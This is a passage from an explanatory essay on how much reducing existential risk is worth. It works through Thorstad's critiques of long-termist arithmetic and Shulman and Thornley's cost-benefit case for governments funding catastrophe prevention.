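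But another participant points out that the credence has to be in a world that is both dangerous now and safe later. Suppose the risk is constant but nobody knows its level, and it's equally likely to be 40 percent or 0.01 percent per century. The average risk this century is then about 20 percent, and the future is worth about 5,000*v* on average. The policy's gain is 0.1*v*, not the roughly 100*v* that comes from multiplying the two-point reduction in risk by the average value of the future. That multiplication overstates the gain because nearly all of the reduction comes in the case where the risk is 40 percent, while nearly all of the future's value is in the case where it is 0.01 percent.

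The same example shows why risk can seem to fall even when nothing has changed. If humanity survived ten more centuries, people would have strong evidence that they had been in the low-risk world all along, and the average risk would drop from 20 to about 0.25 percent. Some critics of Thorstad argue in this way that constant risk is an unrealistic assumption. They are right, but this kind of drop doesn't make today's work more valuable.

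So a modest credence in the time of perils is enough, as long as it rests on something people might do to become safer, such as inventing a universal vaccine. A 10 percent credence doesn't seem unreasonable. The resulting value, 20*v*, is very large, but how close it comes to Bostrom's numbers depends on how long and how large the safe future would be.

### Three mistakes in the arithmetic

The later paper *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) examines the calculations that make the future seem so large. Thorstad thinks the people who make these calculations confuse the risk over all time with the risk in one century, ignore dangers other than the one they are studying, and neglect how populations change.

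Bostrom's cut of one millionth of a percentage point illustrates the confusion about time. To have even a 1 in 100 million chance of lasting a billion years, humanity would need a constant risk of about 1.8 in a million per century (Thorstad gives 1.6), which is about 90,000 times lower than Ord's estimate for this century. This seemingly tiny cut therefore assumes that humanity stays extremely safe for ten million centuries, most of which nobody alive today can influence.

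Uncertainty about the future weakens this criticism. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that humanity, if it survives this century, becomes safe enough to last the whole billion years. Reducing this century's risk by 1 in 100 million would then save one million lives on average. That is one hundredth of Bostrom's figure, but still a great many lives for such a small reduction.

To show the effect of ignoring other dangers, Thorstad reworks a 2017 estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie. They imagined spending 250 billion dollars to cut the risk of biological extinction by 1 percent of its level, in a world where ten billion people would otherwise live on Earth for a million years. In one of their three versions, a biological catastrophe has a chance of 0.005 to 0.014 percent per century. The cost of saving a year of life then changes as follows:

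| Assumption | Cost per year of life saved |
|---|---|
| No other existential risks | $18–50 |
| Total risk of 20% per century, biological risk lower in every century | $7,100–20,000 |
| Total risk of 20% per century, biological risk lower only in this century | $35,000–100,000 |
| Total risk of 1% per century, biological risk lower only in this century | $1,800–5,000 |

Thorstad compares these costs with about 100 dollars per year of life for the best global health charities. People who escape the virus may still die in a nuclear war or some other disaster, so the money saves far fewer future years of life than the original estimate implied. This result also depends on the risk staying at 20 percent permanently.

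His point about populations doesn't depend on that. Birth rates have fallen in most of the world, and in many countries they have for decades been too low to replace the population. He cites a projection by the economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears, who assume that the world settles at 1.66 births per woman. Under that assumption, at most 30 billion more people would ever be born, even without a catastrophe. With 30 billion future lives instead of 10^16, Bostrom's 1-in-100-million reduction in risk would save 300 people on average instead of 100 million.

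Such a projection is uncertain because it assumes that present habits will last for many centuries. Small groups with high birth rates could grow, or people might invent easier ways to raise children. Thorstad answers that birth rates are falling even in the groups that have the most children, and that disposable nappies and washing machines didn't reverse the decline. He concedes that populations of digital minds might behave differently. Still, the number of people the Earth could support is a poor forecast of how many there will be.

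The same problem affects more ambitious forecasts. Christian Tarsney compared spending a million dollars on present health with spending it on preventing extinction, in a model where people spread from star to star at a tenth of the speed of light. Preventing extinction did more good if the later risk stayed below about 1.3 percent per century. When Thorstad allows settlers a thousand years to develop each new world before they move on, that limit falls to 0.145 percent.

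### Preventing catastrophe for people alive today

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue for preventing catastrophes without appealing to the distant future. They think a government that accepted Bostrom's argument would have to demand extreme sacrifices from people alive today for tiny reductions in risk, and that voters would remove it from office. Governments already use cost-benefit analysis to decide whether to widen a road or tighten a pollution limit, so Shulman and Thornley apply it to catastrophes that would kill at least five billion people.

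The method starts with what people will pay to avoid small risks. If 10,000 people would each pay 700 dollars to remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay 7 million dollars to prevent one death on average. That is about the lowest value the US Department of Transportation uses, and its main figure is 11.8 million dollars.

Shulman and Thornley then consider a ten-year American programme that includes vaccine research, monitoring of waste water for new microbes, taking nuclear missiles off high alert, and research on AI safety. They expect it to cost less than 400 billion dollars and to lower the chance of catastrophe during the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. If such a catastrophe killed five in every nine people, the programme would save an average of

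330 million × 5/9 × 0.001 ≈ 183,000

The estimate, rounded down, is 181,500 American lives saved, worth 1.27 trillion dollars at 7 million dollars each. The benefit might not come until the end of the decade, and discounting it by 7 percent a year reduces it to 646 billion. About 80 percent of that, or 517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive. The programme is therefore worth its cost even without counting the benefits to foreigners or future generations.

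In this calculation, a higher risk makes reducing it more valuable, because the number of people to save doesn't shrink as the danger grows. Shulman and Thornley mostly rely on Ord's figures, from which they get a risk of 1.85 percent per decade, so their programme removes about a twentieth of the danger. If the true risk were ten times lower and the programme still removed a twentieth of it, the benefit would be about 65 billion dollars and the government should not pay for it. The programme breaks even at a risk of roughly 11 percent per century. Ord's 10 percent for AI also includes outcomes in which people survive without control of their future, but the calculation counts them all as mass deaths.

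However, they chose cautious values throughout. With a value of 11.8 million dollars per life, a discount rate of 3 percent and a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points, which they consider more realistic, the benefit is over 20 times the cost. But 0.5 points is more than a quarter of the risk they estimate, and they rely mainly on their own judgement that the programme could reduce it by that much.

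The argument about pandemics doesn't depend on guesses about unprecedented events. By one estimate, covid-19 cost the United States 16 trillion dollars. If a pandemic that bad happens about once a century, the chance is 1 percent per year, and lowering it to 0.8 percent would be worth 32 billion dollars a year. Shulman and Thornley expect their pandemic measures to cost less than that, and the measures would also offer some protection against a virus that could kill everyone.

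Shulman and Thornley claim that governments following cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk almost as much as governments devoted to the far future. Refuges are an exception. For example, a 10 billion dollar shelter with a 1 percent chance of saving the 10,000 people inside would save an average of 100 lives, worth 700 million dollars. That is far less than the shelter's cost, so it would fail a cost-benefit test, even though those 10,000 people might be the only ones to survive a catastrophe and prevent human extinction. Shulman and Thornley think governments should build refuges only if present citizens are willing to pay for them out of concern for later generations.
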